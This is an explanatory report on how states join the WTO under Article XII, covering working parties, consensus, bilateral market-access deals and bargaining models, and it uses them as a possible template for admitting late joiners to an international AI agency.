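# WTO accession as a model for joining an international AI agency

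## The WTO, its late joiners and the idea of an AI agency

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva that administers the main treaties on trade between states. It opened on 1 January 1995, and governments outside the founding group have had to negotiate their entry. Accession means joining an organisation or treaty after its founding. The applicant is the government that asks to join, and the incumbents are the members with a say over its entry. A late joiner is any state that seeks entry after the founders have set the rules. China's accession took fifteen years and Russia's took nineteen, and both countries accepted obligations that existing members do not have.

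Governments and researchers have proposed international agencies for artificial intelligence (AI). The founders of any such agency would need a way to admit states that join later. One option is to negotiate the terms of entry, as the WTO has done for three decades.

### What the WTO does

Under its founding agreement (1994), the WTO administers the trade treaties annexed to that agreement, hosts negotiations for new ones, runs a system for settling disputes and reviews its members' trade policies. Its highest authority is the Ministerial Conference, where all members meet at least once every two years. Between those meetings, a General Council, also open to all members, acts in its place. Each member has one vote, except the European Union, which has as many votes as it has member states in the WTO.

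*An introduction to the World Trade Organisation*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, explains that each member draws up its own list of tariff rates and that other members negotiate over the entries that matter to their exporters. Membership adds two constraints on how a government may use its list.

The most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule obliges a WTO member that gives a trade concession to one member to give it to all. In an example from the Hinrich Foundation (2017), South Korea charges a 5% duty on mobile phones and must apply the same rate to phones from every WTO member, including China and Finland. If it cut the duty to 3% for Finland, it would have to do the same for China. The rule's name is misleading, since the rule is meant to prevent favouritism. It has exceptions, of which free trade areas are the best known, but the WTO's annual report for 2025 said that about 74%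 of world goods trade was still on MFN tariff terms, even after that year's new trade measures.

The other constraint is the bound tariff, a ceiling that a member has promised not to exceed. Suppose Korea charged a 5% tariff on phones but had bound it at 8%. It could raise the tariff to 8% at any time, provided it did so for all members. If it raised the tariff to 10% without first renegotiating the ceiling, it would break its promise, and other members could bring a dispute against it.

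For an exporting country, these two rules are much of the reason to join. Other members cannot single out its goods for a higher duty or raise the duty on everyone past the ceiling. A country outside the WTO may well get the same low rates, but only through separate treaties or the importing government's goodwill. Some governments also want membership for domestic reasons. Ethiopia's trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, told a meeting in Geneva in November 2026 that membership would anchor the country's reforms in international law and guard against policy reversal, according to the WTO (2026).

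### Joining "on terms to be agreed"

Under Article XII of the WTO Agreement, any state may accede "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", and so may a separate customs territory with full autonomy over its external trade. Taiwan joined in 2002 as a customs territory, under the name Chinese Taipei. Accession covers the founding agreement and all the multilateral trade agreements annexed to it, so an applicant cannot choose among them.

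Article XII lists no criteria for joining the WTO. It sets no tariff level that an applicant must reach, no test of how market-based its economy must be, and no deadline for existing members to respond. An applicant therefore cannot claim admission by meeting a set standard. The WTO's 2023 annual report describes the requirements only in general terms: a government must bring its economic and trade policies into line with WTO rules and negotiate guaranteed minimum levels of access to its markets. How much access it gives, and how quickly, depends on the bargaining. *WTO Accessions*, a 2013 outline from the US trade office, openly describes the process as an opportunity for existing members to secure market access from the applicant and deal with outstanding trade issues.

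The open wording has some merit. The governments admitted so far range from Samoa to China, and a single tariff level or timetable would probably not have suited both. Incumbents can also use this freedom to be lenient, but an applicant has no way to make them, and that weakness affects everything discussed below.

Approval formally requires a vote. Under Article XII, the majority must be two-thirds of all members, not just of those present. With 166 members, that is 111 votes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO grew out of, also had a two-thirds rule, and the WTO's guide to GATT practice traces the interpretation of that rule to a working party at Annecy in 1949.

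The WTO's first accession followed the text of the WTO agreement. In July 1995 the General Council adopted the report on Ecuador and put its terms of entry to a postal ballot. Raghavan (1995), in *Ecuador's Accession for Ballot*, reported that Ecuador needed the votes of two-thirds of the 105 members at the time, or 70 governments, within 30 days. Ecuador joined in January 1996.

Members soon moved away from balloting. Article IX of the WTO Agreement commits them to continue the GATT's practice of deciding by consensus, with voting as the fallback. A body has reached consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. In November 1995 the General Council adopted procedures for accessions that likewise call for a vote only if consensus fails. The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), the decision that admitted China, cites those procedures alongside Articles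 IX and XII. By 2013 the US outline described consensus as the way members approve accessions, notwithstanding the provisions for a vote.

In a vote, an applicant would need 111 supporters and could ignore the other 55 members. Under consensus it needs no active supporters, but one determined objector can stop it. A small existing member with a single grievance can in principle hold up a very large economy, although whether it dares to depends on politics rather than law.

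Article XIII of the treaty also lets an incumbent choose not to apply WTO rules between itself and a new member. This option, called non-application, makes most sense when members vote on accession, because a government that lost the vote would not have to give the newcomer WTO treatment. Where every incumbent can already block entry, non-application serves more as a way to let an applicant join without applying WTO rules to it.

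The consensus rule is now in dispute. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), published by the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, sorts members' proposals into four groups. One group would change the practice without changing the text, and it includes ideas from Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, whose submission also falls into a second group. Changing the text would be harder, because amendments to Article IX, like those to the GATT articles on MFN treatment and bound tariffs, take effect only when every member has accepted them.

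### Founders, former colonies and applicants

The WTO's founders joined under Article XI rather than Article XII. This let the GATT's existing parties and the European Communities become original members if they accepted the new agreements and had lists of their commitments on goods and services annexed to those agreements. No working party examined their laws as a condition of entry. They did, in a sense, earn their membership by bargaining with one another over tariffs and rules from 1986 to 1994 in the Uruguay Round, the negotiation that produced the WTO, but they were also helping to write those rules. The least-developed countries among them only had to make commitments consistent with their own needs and administrative capacity.

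Original membership of the WTO is more a legal status than a date of joining. Some governments needed time to complete their paperwork, so the WTO had only 105 members when they voted on Ecuador's terms. It eventually had 128 original members, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Thirty years of WTO accessions* (2025), which carries a summary from the WTO.

Many former colonies among those 128 had entered the GATT with little or no negotiation. A colonial power that accepted the GATT could accept it for its colonies too. Once a colony had gained control of its own trade policy, Article XXVI:5(c) allowed the colonial power to sponsor it by declaring that it had this autonomy. The formerVcolony then became a party in its own right, on the terms the colonial power had already accepted for it, and the other parties had no occasion to ask for new ones. When the WTO replaced the GATT, these countries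 could become original members like the rest, though they now had to file lists of commitments.

Article XII has no equivalent of sponsorship, so a former colony that had stayed outside the GATT had to apply like any other applicant. Comoros, a former French colony, joined on 21 August 2024 after negotiating its terms for 17 years (United Nations, 2024). The contrast with sponsorship comes largely from the date and route of entry. It has little to do with the size of the economy or the threat it posed to anyone's industries, since Comoros is tiny.

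Comoros was the 165th member, and Timor-Leste became the 166th later the same month. As of March 2026, 38 of the 166 had joined by negotiation since 1995, according to Future Media News' *China Round Table looks at benefits of World Trade Organization (WTO) accession* (2026). Each of them negotiated with a working party of interested members and made bilateral deals on market access. Ethiopia and Uzbekistan were still negotiating in November 2026. Uzbekistan had applied in December 1994, before the WTO opened. Its talks stopped for 15 years and resumed only in July 2020, according to the WTO's (2026) account of a visit to Tashkent.

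As the WTO's membership grew, its members' share of world trade rose from 87% in 1995 to over 98% today, according to a summary on Bahamas Trade Info. A government that stays out now has hardly any significant trading partners that are also outside.

All WTO members have the same legal status, however they joined. A decision among the WTO's founding texts recognises that the WTO Agreement "does not distinguish in any way" between members that accepted it as founders and members that acceded later. Their obligations, however, can differ. Because Article XII leaves the terms of accession open, existing members can ask an applicant for promises they have never made themselves, or withhold protections they enjoy.

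Trade lawyers call an obligation "WTO-plus" when it requires more of a new member than the WTO agreements require of members generally. A promise to abolish export taxes is an example, since the general rules allow such taxes.

A WTO-minus term gives a new member less protection than the WTO agreements give other members. For instance, it might let existing members restrict the new member's exports on weaker grounds than they would need against one another.

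### What an AI agency would be

An AI agency is an intergovernmental body, existing or proposed, that sets or checks rules for AI or shares access to it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined four designs: a commission to build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities, an organisation to set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced systems, and a joint project for safety research. The paper left open how to persuade states to take part in the standards body, but suggested, more speculatively, that shared access to the technology might be an incentive. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collected 49 proposals for new bodies and listed the choice between consensus and majority voting among the unsettled questions. Governments have since taken modest steps. In July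 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and in August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a recurring dialogue between governments. The UN dialogue is open to every UN member, but a body with its own membership will face the question of entry, because it will almost certainly start with some important states outside. Its founders could offer latecomers the terms they accepted themselves, publish criteria that any state may meet, or copy the WTO's Article XII and negotiate case by case. If the founders set no entry rules, the decision will fall to whichever states are members when the first latecomer applies.

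No published proposal appears to model entry to an AI agency on WTO accession, so the comparison is an untested analogy. The precedents that Ho and colleagues cite for their standards body are the agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy and the task force against money laundering. Experience with the WTO suggests that where membership is valuable and the terms of entry are negotiable, incumbents are likely to ask latecomers for more than they gave themselves. In trade, incumbents can usually wait, because delay mostly harms the applicant. That may not hold for AI. If the agency exists to limit dangerous development, a state with a great deal of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) could harm the incumbents more than itself by staying out, and could then set the terms of its entry.

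## How a working party examines an applicant

Article XII leaves the terms of entry open, so members have to write new ones for each applicant. They do this in a working party, a group of members that examines one applicant's trade laws and drafts its terms of entry. Meanwhile, individual members bargain with the applicant over tariffs and access for service companies. The applicant must finish both sets of talks before members will approve its entry.

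*Introduction to Memorandum on the Foreign Trade Regime* (Varyanik, 2020) sets out the sequence that the WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, teaches applicants. The table simplifies this sequence, since in practice applicants negotiate bilateral deals during the examination.

| Step | Who acts | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Applicant | Letter asking to join |
| Creation of the working party | All members, in the General Council | Decision of the Council |
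| Description of trade rules | Applicant | Memorandum on the foreign trade regime |
| Examination | Working party and applicant | Questions, replies, legislative action plan |
| Record of the examination | Secretariat | Factual summary |
| Drafting of terms | Working party, applicant and Secretariat | Draft report with commitment paragraphs |
| Bilateral deals | Applicant and each interested member | Signed agreements, then schedules for goods and services |
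| Final package | Working party | Report, draft decision, protocol and schedules |
| Approval | General Council or Ministerial Conference | Decision on accession |
| Ratification | Applicant | Notice of acceptance |

### Applying and finding examiners

A government applies by writing to the WTO's Director-General, and the General Council then sets up the working party. Ethiopia applied on 13 January 2003 and had a working party by 10 February. But the Council decides by consensus, so a single member's objection can delay an applicant before anyone has looked at its laws. Syria applied in October 2001 and waited until May 2010 for its working party. Varyanik lists both dates but gives no reason for the delay.

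Any WTO member may join a working party. Neighbours and large exporters have the most reason to join. A member with little at stake can stay away and still benefit from any tariff cuts the others obtain, because of the MFN rule. The fifth meeting of Uzbekistan's working party, in June 2022, drew more than 60 delegations, and 25 members declared their support, according to Kun.uz's *Fifth meeting of working group on Uzbekistan’s accession to WTO* (2022).

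Members can also ask for talks late in the process, so an applicant can't be sure it knows every member it will have to negotiate with. Kazakhstan opened market access talks with Uzbekistan only in February 2026, more than 31 years after Uzbekistan applied. The two governments finished in October, according to ПРАЙМ's *Узбекистан и Казахстан завершили переговоры о вступлении в ВТО* (2026).

The chair is normally an ambassador from one of the members. Sung-yo Choi of South Korea chairs Uzbekistan's working party, and Rebecca Fisher-Lamb of the United Kingdom chairs Ethiopia's. A chair runs the meetings and consults the applicant and the members between meetings, but cannot overrule anyone. Some working parties have no chair. In its annual report on accessions for 2020, the WTO (2021) counted 13 chairs and ten vacancies, some of them for applicants that had not yet given members anything to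 examine.

### The memorandum and the questions

The applicant's first big task is the memorandum on the foreign trade regime, a description of the laws and policies that affect its trade. The WTO prescribes the outline, which covers the economy in general, the powers of each branch of government, the rules for goods, services and intellectual property, and the applicant's existing trade agreements. A typical memorandum has about 300 paragraphs and 30 annexes, and the applicant sends it with its current tariff schedule and copies of its laws. Much of the content concerns domestic matters, such as privatisation, price controls and how courts can review officials' decisions.

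No single ministry holds all of this, so Varyanik advises applicants to form a core group with contacts in each one. Estonia filed its memorandum five days after it got a working party in March 1994, while Ethiopia took almost four years, until January 2007. As of December 2020, five applicants, including Libya, had working parties but had filed nothing.

A memorandum also goes out of date when talks stop. Uzbekistan filed one in 1998 and another in 2019, shortly before its working party met again. If an AI agency asked applicants for a similar account of their AI laws and compute, this problem would presumably be worse, since examiners would learn very little from a four-year-old inventory of chips.

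Members read the memorandum and send written questions. The applicant answers in writing, the working party meets to discuss the answers, and members who are still unsatisfied ask again. Varyanik tells applicants to expect 100 to 200 questions on the memorandum, but the median for completed accessions in the same slides is about 310, and the range is from 38 for Chinese Taipei to 1,751 for Viet Nam. The number of questions seems to have little to do with how long accession takes. The Kyrgyz Republic received 779 and joined faster than any other applicant, while Saudi Arabia received 186 and took more than twelve years.

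The applicant must also change any laws that break WTO rules. It keeps a legislative action plan, which lists the laws it still has to pass or amend and when it expects to do so. It updates the plan as the talks go on, and members check the new laws against it. Before the seventh meeting, in November 2023, Uzbekistan filed a revised plan, copies of enacted and draft laws, a list of state-owned enterprises and a draft notification of its subsidies, according to its own statement to the working party (WTO, 2023).

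Some of the changes are small. For example, Uzbekistan now charges foreign-invested and local companies the same registration fee. The state news agency UZA reports this in *Özbekistonda JSTga aʼzo böliş jarayoni doirasida amalga oşirilayotgan işlar yuqori baholandi* (2026), and puts the number of legal acts aligned with WTO rules since 2023 at more than 200.

This work can stall in ministries and parliaments that the trade negotiators do not control. At Uzbekistan's July 2026 meeting, members said some laws were coming more slowly than expected, according to UZ24's *O‘zbekiston JSTga a’zolikni 2026-yilda yakunlashni rejalashtirmoqda*. They also wanted more information on currency regulation, import procedures, investment policy, competition and technical barriers to trade.

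### Drafting the terms

As the applicant answers members' questions, the Secretariat compiles a factual summary, which records the points members have raised and the applicant's replies but contains no promises. When members think they know enough, the Secretariat begins to turn the summary into a draft working party report, often starting with a partial version called the "elements" of a draft report. Uzbekistan had a factual summary in June 2022 and was at the elements stage in May 2024, and by January 2025 members had gone through the full draft once, according to the Tashkent Times.

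The draft report adds commitment paragraphs, in which the applicant promises to take or stop specific actions. The accession protocol, the treaty that contains the applicant's terms of entry, refers to these paragraphs by number and makes them legally binding. The rest of the report is mostly a record of the discussion.

The working party adopts its report by consensus, so any member taking part can hold up the whole report by refusing to accept one paragraph. A member can easily do this without openly opposing the accession, by sending another round of questions or insisting on seeing a law in force before it agrees to the wording.

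Farm subsidies are a current example. WTO rules exempt trade-distorting farm support up to a "de minimis" threshold, generally 10% of the value of production for developing countries and 5% for developed countries. Uzbekistan wants the developing-country level, according to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). In July 2026 its chief negotiator, Azizbek Urunov, told the working party that discussions on the matter with the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm-exporting countries, were nearly over. In November the WTO still named agreement on farm support as one of the keys to finishing the accession.

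### From the final package to membership

Once the applicant has signed its bilateral deals and deposited them with the Secretariat, the staff merge them into one schedule for goods and one for services. The members that signed the deals then check both schedules. A single unsigned deal can keep the schedules incomplete.

At its last meeting the working party reviews the whole package and adopts it "ad referendum", meaning subject to approval by the General Council or the Ministerial Conference. That body also decides by consensus, so members have another chance to object.

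Some existing members need approval at home before they can agree to admit an applicant. Uzbekistan hoped its accession would be approved at the Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. In February the European Commission, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision establishing the position to be taken* (2026), asked EU member governments for authority to join a consensus in Uzbekistan's favour. The proposal also covered any later meeting of the General Council, so the Commission had evidently allowed for a delay. The working party had not yet scheduled its final meeting at that point, and the conference ended without admitting Uzbekistan.

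After winning approval, the applicant must still ratify the protocol under its own constitution, which usually means a vote in parliament. It becomes a member 30 days after it accepts the protocol. Comoros and Timor-Leste won approval in February 2024 and became members about six months later. A parliament can reject the terms or delay accepting them, but it cannot change them unless its negotiators reopen talks in Geneva.

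### Ethiopia and Uzbekistan in late 2026

None of these steps has a deadline. The working party meets again when it has enough new material. How soon that happens depends on how fast the applicant files documents and passes laws, and on how many more questions members ask. An applicant can announce a target year, but members have no duty to meet it.

Ethiopia's accession was inactive for eight years before its working party met again in January 2020. The eighth meeting took place on 9 and 10 November 2026, a month after a new government took office. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026), Ethiopia reported that it had reviewed more than 460 legal instruments. It had also changed its rules on foreign exchange, customs and taxation since the previous meeting. Work continued on export taxes, additional import charges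 and intellectual property.

Ethiopia had by then signed 11 of the 17 bilateral deals under negotiation, including one with New Zealand in June (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Reaches Another Major Milestone in WTO Accession Journey*, 2026). The WTO said many of the remaining six were close to conclusion. After the meeting, members still have until 8 December to send more written questions, and the Secretariat has to revise and shorten the draft report. It can merge the bilateral deals into schedules only once it has received all of them. The WTO gave no date for a ninth meeting and said the timing would depend on progress.

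In March, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala welcomed Ethiopia's commitment to finish its accession by 2026, according to ENA's *WTO Director-General Praises Ethiopia’s Progress in Accession Talks* (2026). So much work remained in November that this target is out of reach, and Ethiopia's trade minister asked members for pragmatism and flexibility.

Uzbekistan has made more progress on its bilateral deals, but its case suggests that these are a poor measure of how close an applicant is to joining. By early October 2026 it had completed 33 bilateral negotiations, and its working party had met 13 times. Yet members sent more than 150 written questions after the thirteenth meeting, and the two sides had agreed on only nine commitment paragraphs, according to UZA. The draft report contained 62 draft commitments in March, up from 56, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Aims to Complete WTO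 Accession in 2026*. If the total stayed about the same, roughly 85% were still open in October.

The gap probably exists because a bilateral deal needs the consent of one other government, while a commitment paragraph needs the consent of every member of the working party. The unsettled paragraphs also concern central parts of Uzbekistan's economic system, including state-owned enterprises, pricing policy, subsidies and exclusive rights to trade.

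The Uzbek government answered more than 200 questions for the two meetings of 2025, according to gov.uz's *Progress of Uzbekistan’s accession to the World Trade Organization reviewed* (2026), and more than 400 for the two meetings of 2026, according to UZA's *JSTga aʼzo böliş* (2026). The rise suggests that the examination is not winding down, although the two totals may not count questions in the same way. It need not mean hostility, since new draft laws give members more to ask about. The totals are hard to reconcile with a claim by Urunov, an Uzbek official, who in July called the falling number of written questions proof of progress, as UZ24 reported.

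Uzbekistan completed its 34th bilateral negotiation, with Kazakhstan, in mid-October. In early November Choi went to Tashkent, the first visit by a chair since the talks resumed in 2020, and said the main task was to turn members' general support into agreement on specific issues. Uzbekistan still has to complete its last bilateral deals and agree on the wording of its final commitments before the fourteenth meeting, according to Trend.Az's *Uzbekistan seeks to accelerate WTO accession negotiations* (2026). In July Choi had hoped to hold that meeting in late autumn, but the WTO gave no date after the visit, so Uzbekistan will almost certainly miss its target of finishing in 2026 as well.

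### How long accessions take

The WTO has published how long each of the 36 accessions completed by the end of 2020 took, from the creation of the working party to the start of membership. The median was nine years and three months, and the average was ten years and two months. The Kyrgyz Republic was the fastest, at two years and eight months. Seychelles and Kazakhstan were the slowest, at 19 years and nine months each. Only two governments have joined since. Comoros took longer than the median and Timor-Leste took less, at nearly eight years, so the median is unchanged.

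Least-developed countries took an average of 12 years and six months, compared with nine years and four months for others, even though members agreed in 2001 to give them priority. Small administrations have fewer people to write memoranda and draft laws, which may explain some of the difference.

Accessions also appear to have slowed down. The median accession took about five and a half years for the 12 governments that joined by the end of 2000, and almost 14 years for the 11 that joined between 2012 and 2016. Part of the difference arises because many governments applied in the early 1990s and only the quick ones could have finished by 2000, so the slow ones fall into the later group.

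More importantly, these figures leave out applicants that have not finished. Of the 23 applicants on the WTO's list at the end of 2020, 21 had still not joined by March 2026. Sixteen of those had waited longer than Seychelles or Kazakhstan did. Algeria's working party dates from 1987, Uzbekistan's is almost 32 years old, and Ethiopia's is nearly 24. A new applicant that planned on nine years would be basing its estimate only on the governments that succeeded.

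Applicants spend much of the wait not negotiating. More than 20 governments were waiting to join, but accession working parties held five meetings in total in 2018, four in 2019 and four in 2020. The pandemic partly explains the 2020 figure but not the earlier ones. Civil wars and changes of government stop some applicants from working on their accession, and others lose interest for a decade, as Uzbekistan apparently did. The WTO keeps their applications open, and when they return, often with a new memorandum, the working party starts its questions again.

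## How bilateral deals set the price of entry

The working party decides which rules an applicant must follow. The applicant's bilateral deals with existing members determine how far it must open its markets.

Almost all the concessions come from the applicant. Earlier trade rounds fixed the incumbents' tariff commitments, and an accession normally leaves them unchanged, as Lai (2008) notes in *The Most-Favored Nation Rule in Club Enlargement Negotiation*. Every new member gets much the same access to the incumbents' markets, but how much it gives in return varies.

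### Request and offer

The applicant first makes an offer, which lists the tariff ceiling it would commit to for each product and the service sectors it would open to foreign companies. Interested incumbents respond by requesting lower ceilings on products they export, or the removal of restrictions that keep their banks and insurers out. The applicant meets each of these members and keeps revising its offer until that member is willing to sign. Most incumbents care about only part of the list. A country that exports little besides beef may ask about only a few dozen of the thousands of products.

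Bilateral negotiations take many meetings. Chinese Taipei held about 200 with thirty members, according to the WTO's *Accessions à l'OMC*. Saudi Arabia held 365 rounds of bilateral talks, compared with 14 rounds in its working party, according to Kennard (2017) in *The Politics of Expertise*.

Suppose an applicant offers to bind its tariff on tractors at 20%. One incumbent settles at 15%, but another, which makes more tractors, holds out for 10%. When the Secretariat merges the deals, the schedule records 10%, and that ceiling applies to tractors from every member, including the one that settled at 15% and all those that never negotiated. *The WTO Accession Process* (Grammling, 2009), a fact sheet from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, says that the strictest bilateral conditions apply to everyone under MFN. The same rule covers services. If one incumbent wins the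 right for its companies to own 49% of a local insurer and another wins 60%, companies from all members may own 60%.

The merged schedule can be stricter than any single deal. Suppose the first incumbent negotiated tariff limits of 15% on tractors and 5% on wine, while the second negotiated 10% on tractors and 12% on wine. The schedule takes the lower figure for each product, so the applicant is bound at 10% on tractors and 5% on wine, a combination that neither incumbent asked for.

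### Free riding and further demands

The incumbent that settled at 15% gained nothing on tractors by negotiating, since it would have received the 10% ceiling anyway. Many members therefore leave the negotiating to others. Morocco had sat on nearly a third of all working parties, but Kennard quotes a Moroccan negotiator explaining that it made no demands on developing countries that wanted to join, because "industrialized countries are doing a much better job than we can do!" Only 13 of the 38 members of Tajikistan's working party negotiated over tariffs, and only nine of the 66 on Laos's did.

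A large exporter has less reason to leave the negotiating to others, because it gets much of the benefit itself. The United States has taken part in every accession. Active negotiators can also obtain "initial negotiating rights" on a product, which entitle them to take part in negotiations if the new member later wants to raise its tariff ceiling on that product.

Because the bilateral deals are merged, each further deal can only make the applicant's terms stricter. Once one incumbent has secured a 15% tariff on tractors, others have no reason to ask for 18%. Those that negotiate later will ask for less than 15% or turn to products no one has raised yet. Lai points out that any deal the applicant makes can become more burdensome through later talks with someone else.

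An applicant that foresees this will hold something back. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO*, modelled a government that negotiates under MFN with one partner and then with another. The second partner receives whatever the first was given without offering anything in return, so the government may offer the first very little to keep something to bargain with, which they call foot-dragging. In the tractor example, the applicant has a reason to start at 20% even if it could easily accept 10%, and the talks last longer as a result.

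In the same model, the partner that settles first runs a risk, because a later deal can reduce the value of what it won. For example, an incumbent that obtained a low tariff ceiling on butter loses some of its advantage if another incumbent obtains an even lower one on margarine. Bagwell and Staiger argue that other trade rules, such as the right to renegotiate and to complain about lost benefits, keep both problems in check. In an accession, an incumbent that settled early has a more direct safeguard, because it can still object to the final package if a later deal has hurt it.

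### What a veto is worth

In a simple model, an applicant gains less from entry when there are more incumbents. Suppose entry is worth b to the applicant, and legal reform and adjustment at home reduce that gain by k. Suppose also that each of n incumbents holds a veto and wants a concession for not using it. If each concession reduces the applicant's gain by x, the applicant keeps b − k − nx.

In each bilateral talk the two sides take the other deals as given and split the gain that remains equally between them. The incumbent therefore gets exactly as much as the applicant keeps:

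x = b − k − nx, which gives x = (b − k)/(n + 1)

The applicant also keeps an equal share, (b − k)/(n + 1), where n is the number of incumbents with a veto. If b − k is 90, the applicant keeps 45 when one incumbent has a veto, 30 when two do and 9 when nine do. With nine vetoes, the incumbents take 81 between them, although in this model they lose nothing by admitting the applicant.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. Everyone knows b and k, both sides in each negotiation are equally patient, and nobody gains anything if the talks fail. All the deals take effect together, and each incumbent receives a payment that benefits no one else.

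How much the applicant keeps depends heavily on when the deals become final. If it locked in one deal before starting the next, each incumbent would take half of what the previous ones had left, so the applicant would keep 22.5 with two incumbents and less than 0.2 with nine. Lai notes that neither the applicant nor the incumbents negotiating last would want this, and so assumes that no deal is final until all of them are. WTO practice is close to that assumption, because the deals bind the applicant only as part of the final package.

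The assumption that each incumbent gets a separate concession is less accurate, since under MFN a tariff cut goes to everyone. Suppose nine incumbents benefit equally from any cut. To give one of them a benefit of y, the applicant must give up 9y, so it resists harder in every negotiation, which Lai calls the "hardened bargainer" effect. The standard Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (90 − 9y) × y, which gives y = 5. The applicant gives up 45 and keeps 45, the same as it would against a single incumbent with a veto.

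MFN can also hurt the applicant if one incumbent is much harder to satisfy than the rest. Suppose there are two incumbents, and one expects to lose 30 from the applicant's entry because its industries will face new competition, so it will accept nothing below 30 in return. With separate payments, the applicant compensates it, the three parties split the remaining 60, and the applicant keeps 20. Under MFN, the applicant must give the other incumbent the same 30, which leaves only 30 to bargain over, and the applicant keeps 15. Lai calls this the "free-rider" effect. In his full model, which also allows for competition between incumbents in the applicant's market, the effect grows as the incumbents become more unlike one another. The hardened bargainer effect is more likely to outweigh it when there are many members or a large gain to divide.

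The harsher formula, (b − k)/(n + 1), therefore applies to demands that benefit only one incumbent, such as a licence for a particular insurer or, in Georgia's negotiations with Russia, control over a disputed border. MFN does not discourage such demands. This suggests that an AI agency without an equivalent of MFN would expose late joiners to the harsher formula on every demand, since each incumbent could ask for something that only it would receive.

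### How real talks depart from the model

Usually, far fewer members bargain than could. Most have no reason to start a dispute with a country they hardly trade with, and a government gains nothing from a veto that nobody expects it to use. If all 166 members used their vetoes to bargain, the formula would leave the applicant with about half a unit out of 90. Laos faced nine active tariff negotiators, so the formula would leave it with 9 units.

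The equal split is also doubtful, because each side's share depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets without a deal. Delay hurts the applicant far more than it hurts most incumbents, so those incumbents can insist on more than half. But some of what the model counts as a loss to the applicant may not be one. A government that wants to cut tariffs anyway, and has been losing the argument with its own industries, may welcome a foreign demand to cut them.

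Incumbents with a political interest in an applicant can press the others to settle, or even offer them something in return. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf, 2017) describes how the United States did this for Japan, which joined the GATT in 1955. The United States negotiated with other members on Japan's behalf and offered better access to the American market to those that gave Japan tariff concessions. Some members were still unwilling to treat Japan as an equal, so they approved its membership but denied it MFN treatment for several years. The WTO's non-application clause offers reluctant incumbents a similar alternative to a veto, but the applicant then gets less from joining.

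An applicant rarely knows which incumbents would hold out, or over what, and this uncertainty favours the incumbents. If entry is valuable enough, the applicant may be safer offering more than any of them would have insisted on.

### Which applicants give more

*Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) examined the tariff commitments of 18 recent entrants at the six-digit level of the customs classification, which distinguishes thousands of products. After controlling for a range of country characteristics and each product's protection before accession, it found that countries whose markets were more valuable to exporters had to liberalise more. In an ordinary trade round, a government can trade access to a valuable market for access elsewhere. An applicant has nothing comparable to ask for, so a valuable market mainly leads members to request more concessions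 from it.

Pelc found that middle-income countries received the strictest terms and had to make the largest relative adjustments. Members showed restraint towards the poorest applicants, and the richest got better terms, which Pelc attributes to their bargaining expertise. Democracies opened their economies more than other governments did overall, but protected key industries more successfully.

Davis and Wilf dispute that trade interests decide who gets in. They studied applications and accessions from 1948 to 2014. To explain how long negotiations took, they used a Cox model, a statistical method for estimating how quickly an event happens, on 80 countries, 62 of which had joined by the end of the period. Applicants whose votes in the UN General Assembly resembled those of the United States finished faster. Voting similarity was measured from −100 to 100, and each additional point went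 with a 1.1% higher chance of completing the talks in a given year. A 38-point difference, roughly that between Bulgaria in the early 1980s and Bolivia over the preceding decades, corresponds to a chance about 50% higher. Neither the applicant's openness to trade nor the share of its trade conducted with members had a statistically significant association with the length of the talks.

The applications of South Korea and Iran help to show how bilateral deals affect entry. South Korea had high tariffs and export subsidies when it applied to the GATT in 1966, but it had received assurances that it would not have to liberalise much. The United States withdrew its demands on cars, other members added none, and Korea joined in 1967 after only three meetings of its working party. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996. The United States blocked the creation of a working party until 2005, when it and the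 Europeans allowed one as an incentive in the nuclear talks. Iran then took four years to file its memorandum, so it caused some of the delay itself. For years afterwards, members would not agree on a chair for the working party.

The two studies conflict less than their framing suggests, because Pelc explains the depth of tariff commitments and Davis and Wilf explain the length of negotiations. An applicant could make deep commitments quickly, or wait decades and then get lenient terms. Davis and Wilf report that politically aligned applicants made smaller tariff cuts and fewer written commitments, but these are simple correlations without controls. Pelc's product-level evidence is probably the better guide to how much applicants concede. Davis and Wilf have stronger evidence on how long applicants wait, though it is observational and much of it comes from the GATT period, when terms were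 looser.

Terms have become more demanding since then. WTO applicants must bring their policies into line with a broader set of rules than GATT applicants did, according to Jones's article *The Political Economy of WTO Accession* (2009), which Davis and Wilf cite. The two also find that negotiations have taken longer on average since 1995. In Kennard's data on the WTO period, the average applicant made 42 policy commitments, with a standard deviation of 33, and the number rose steeply over two decades. The share of commitments in five areas, including services, intellectual property and technical standards, rose from 15% in the WTO's first five years to 41% in the most recent period Kennard covers.

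This could mean that incumbents have learned to ask for more, or that the remaining applicants had economies further from WTO rules. The second would lengthen both the list of commitments and the wait even if incumbents had not become more demanding. Averages over time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why incumbents take part

Working parties attract many members, which is odd if free riding is so easy. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, argues that members join to be able to delay an applicant or extract concessions from it. On this account, a member is more likely to join if its trade with the applicant is large relative to its own income, unless they already have a preferential trade agreement. It is also more likely to join if the two countries export similar goods to the same markets, because a competitor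 with secure access is a threat and delaying it is valuable in itself. It is less likely to join if both have trade agreements with the same large third countries, because they already compete there on preferential terms. Neumayer tested these three factors on working party membership since 1968.

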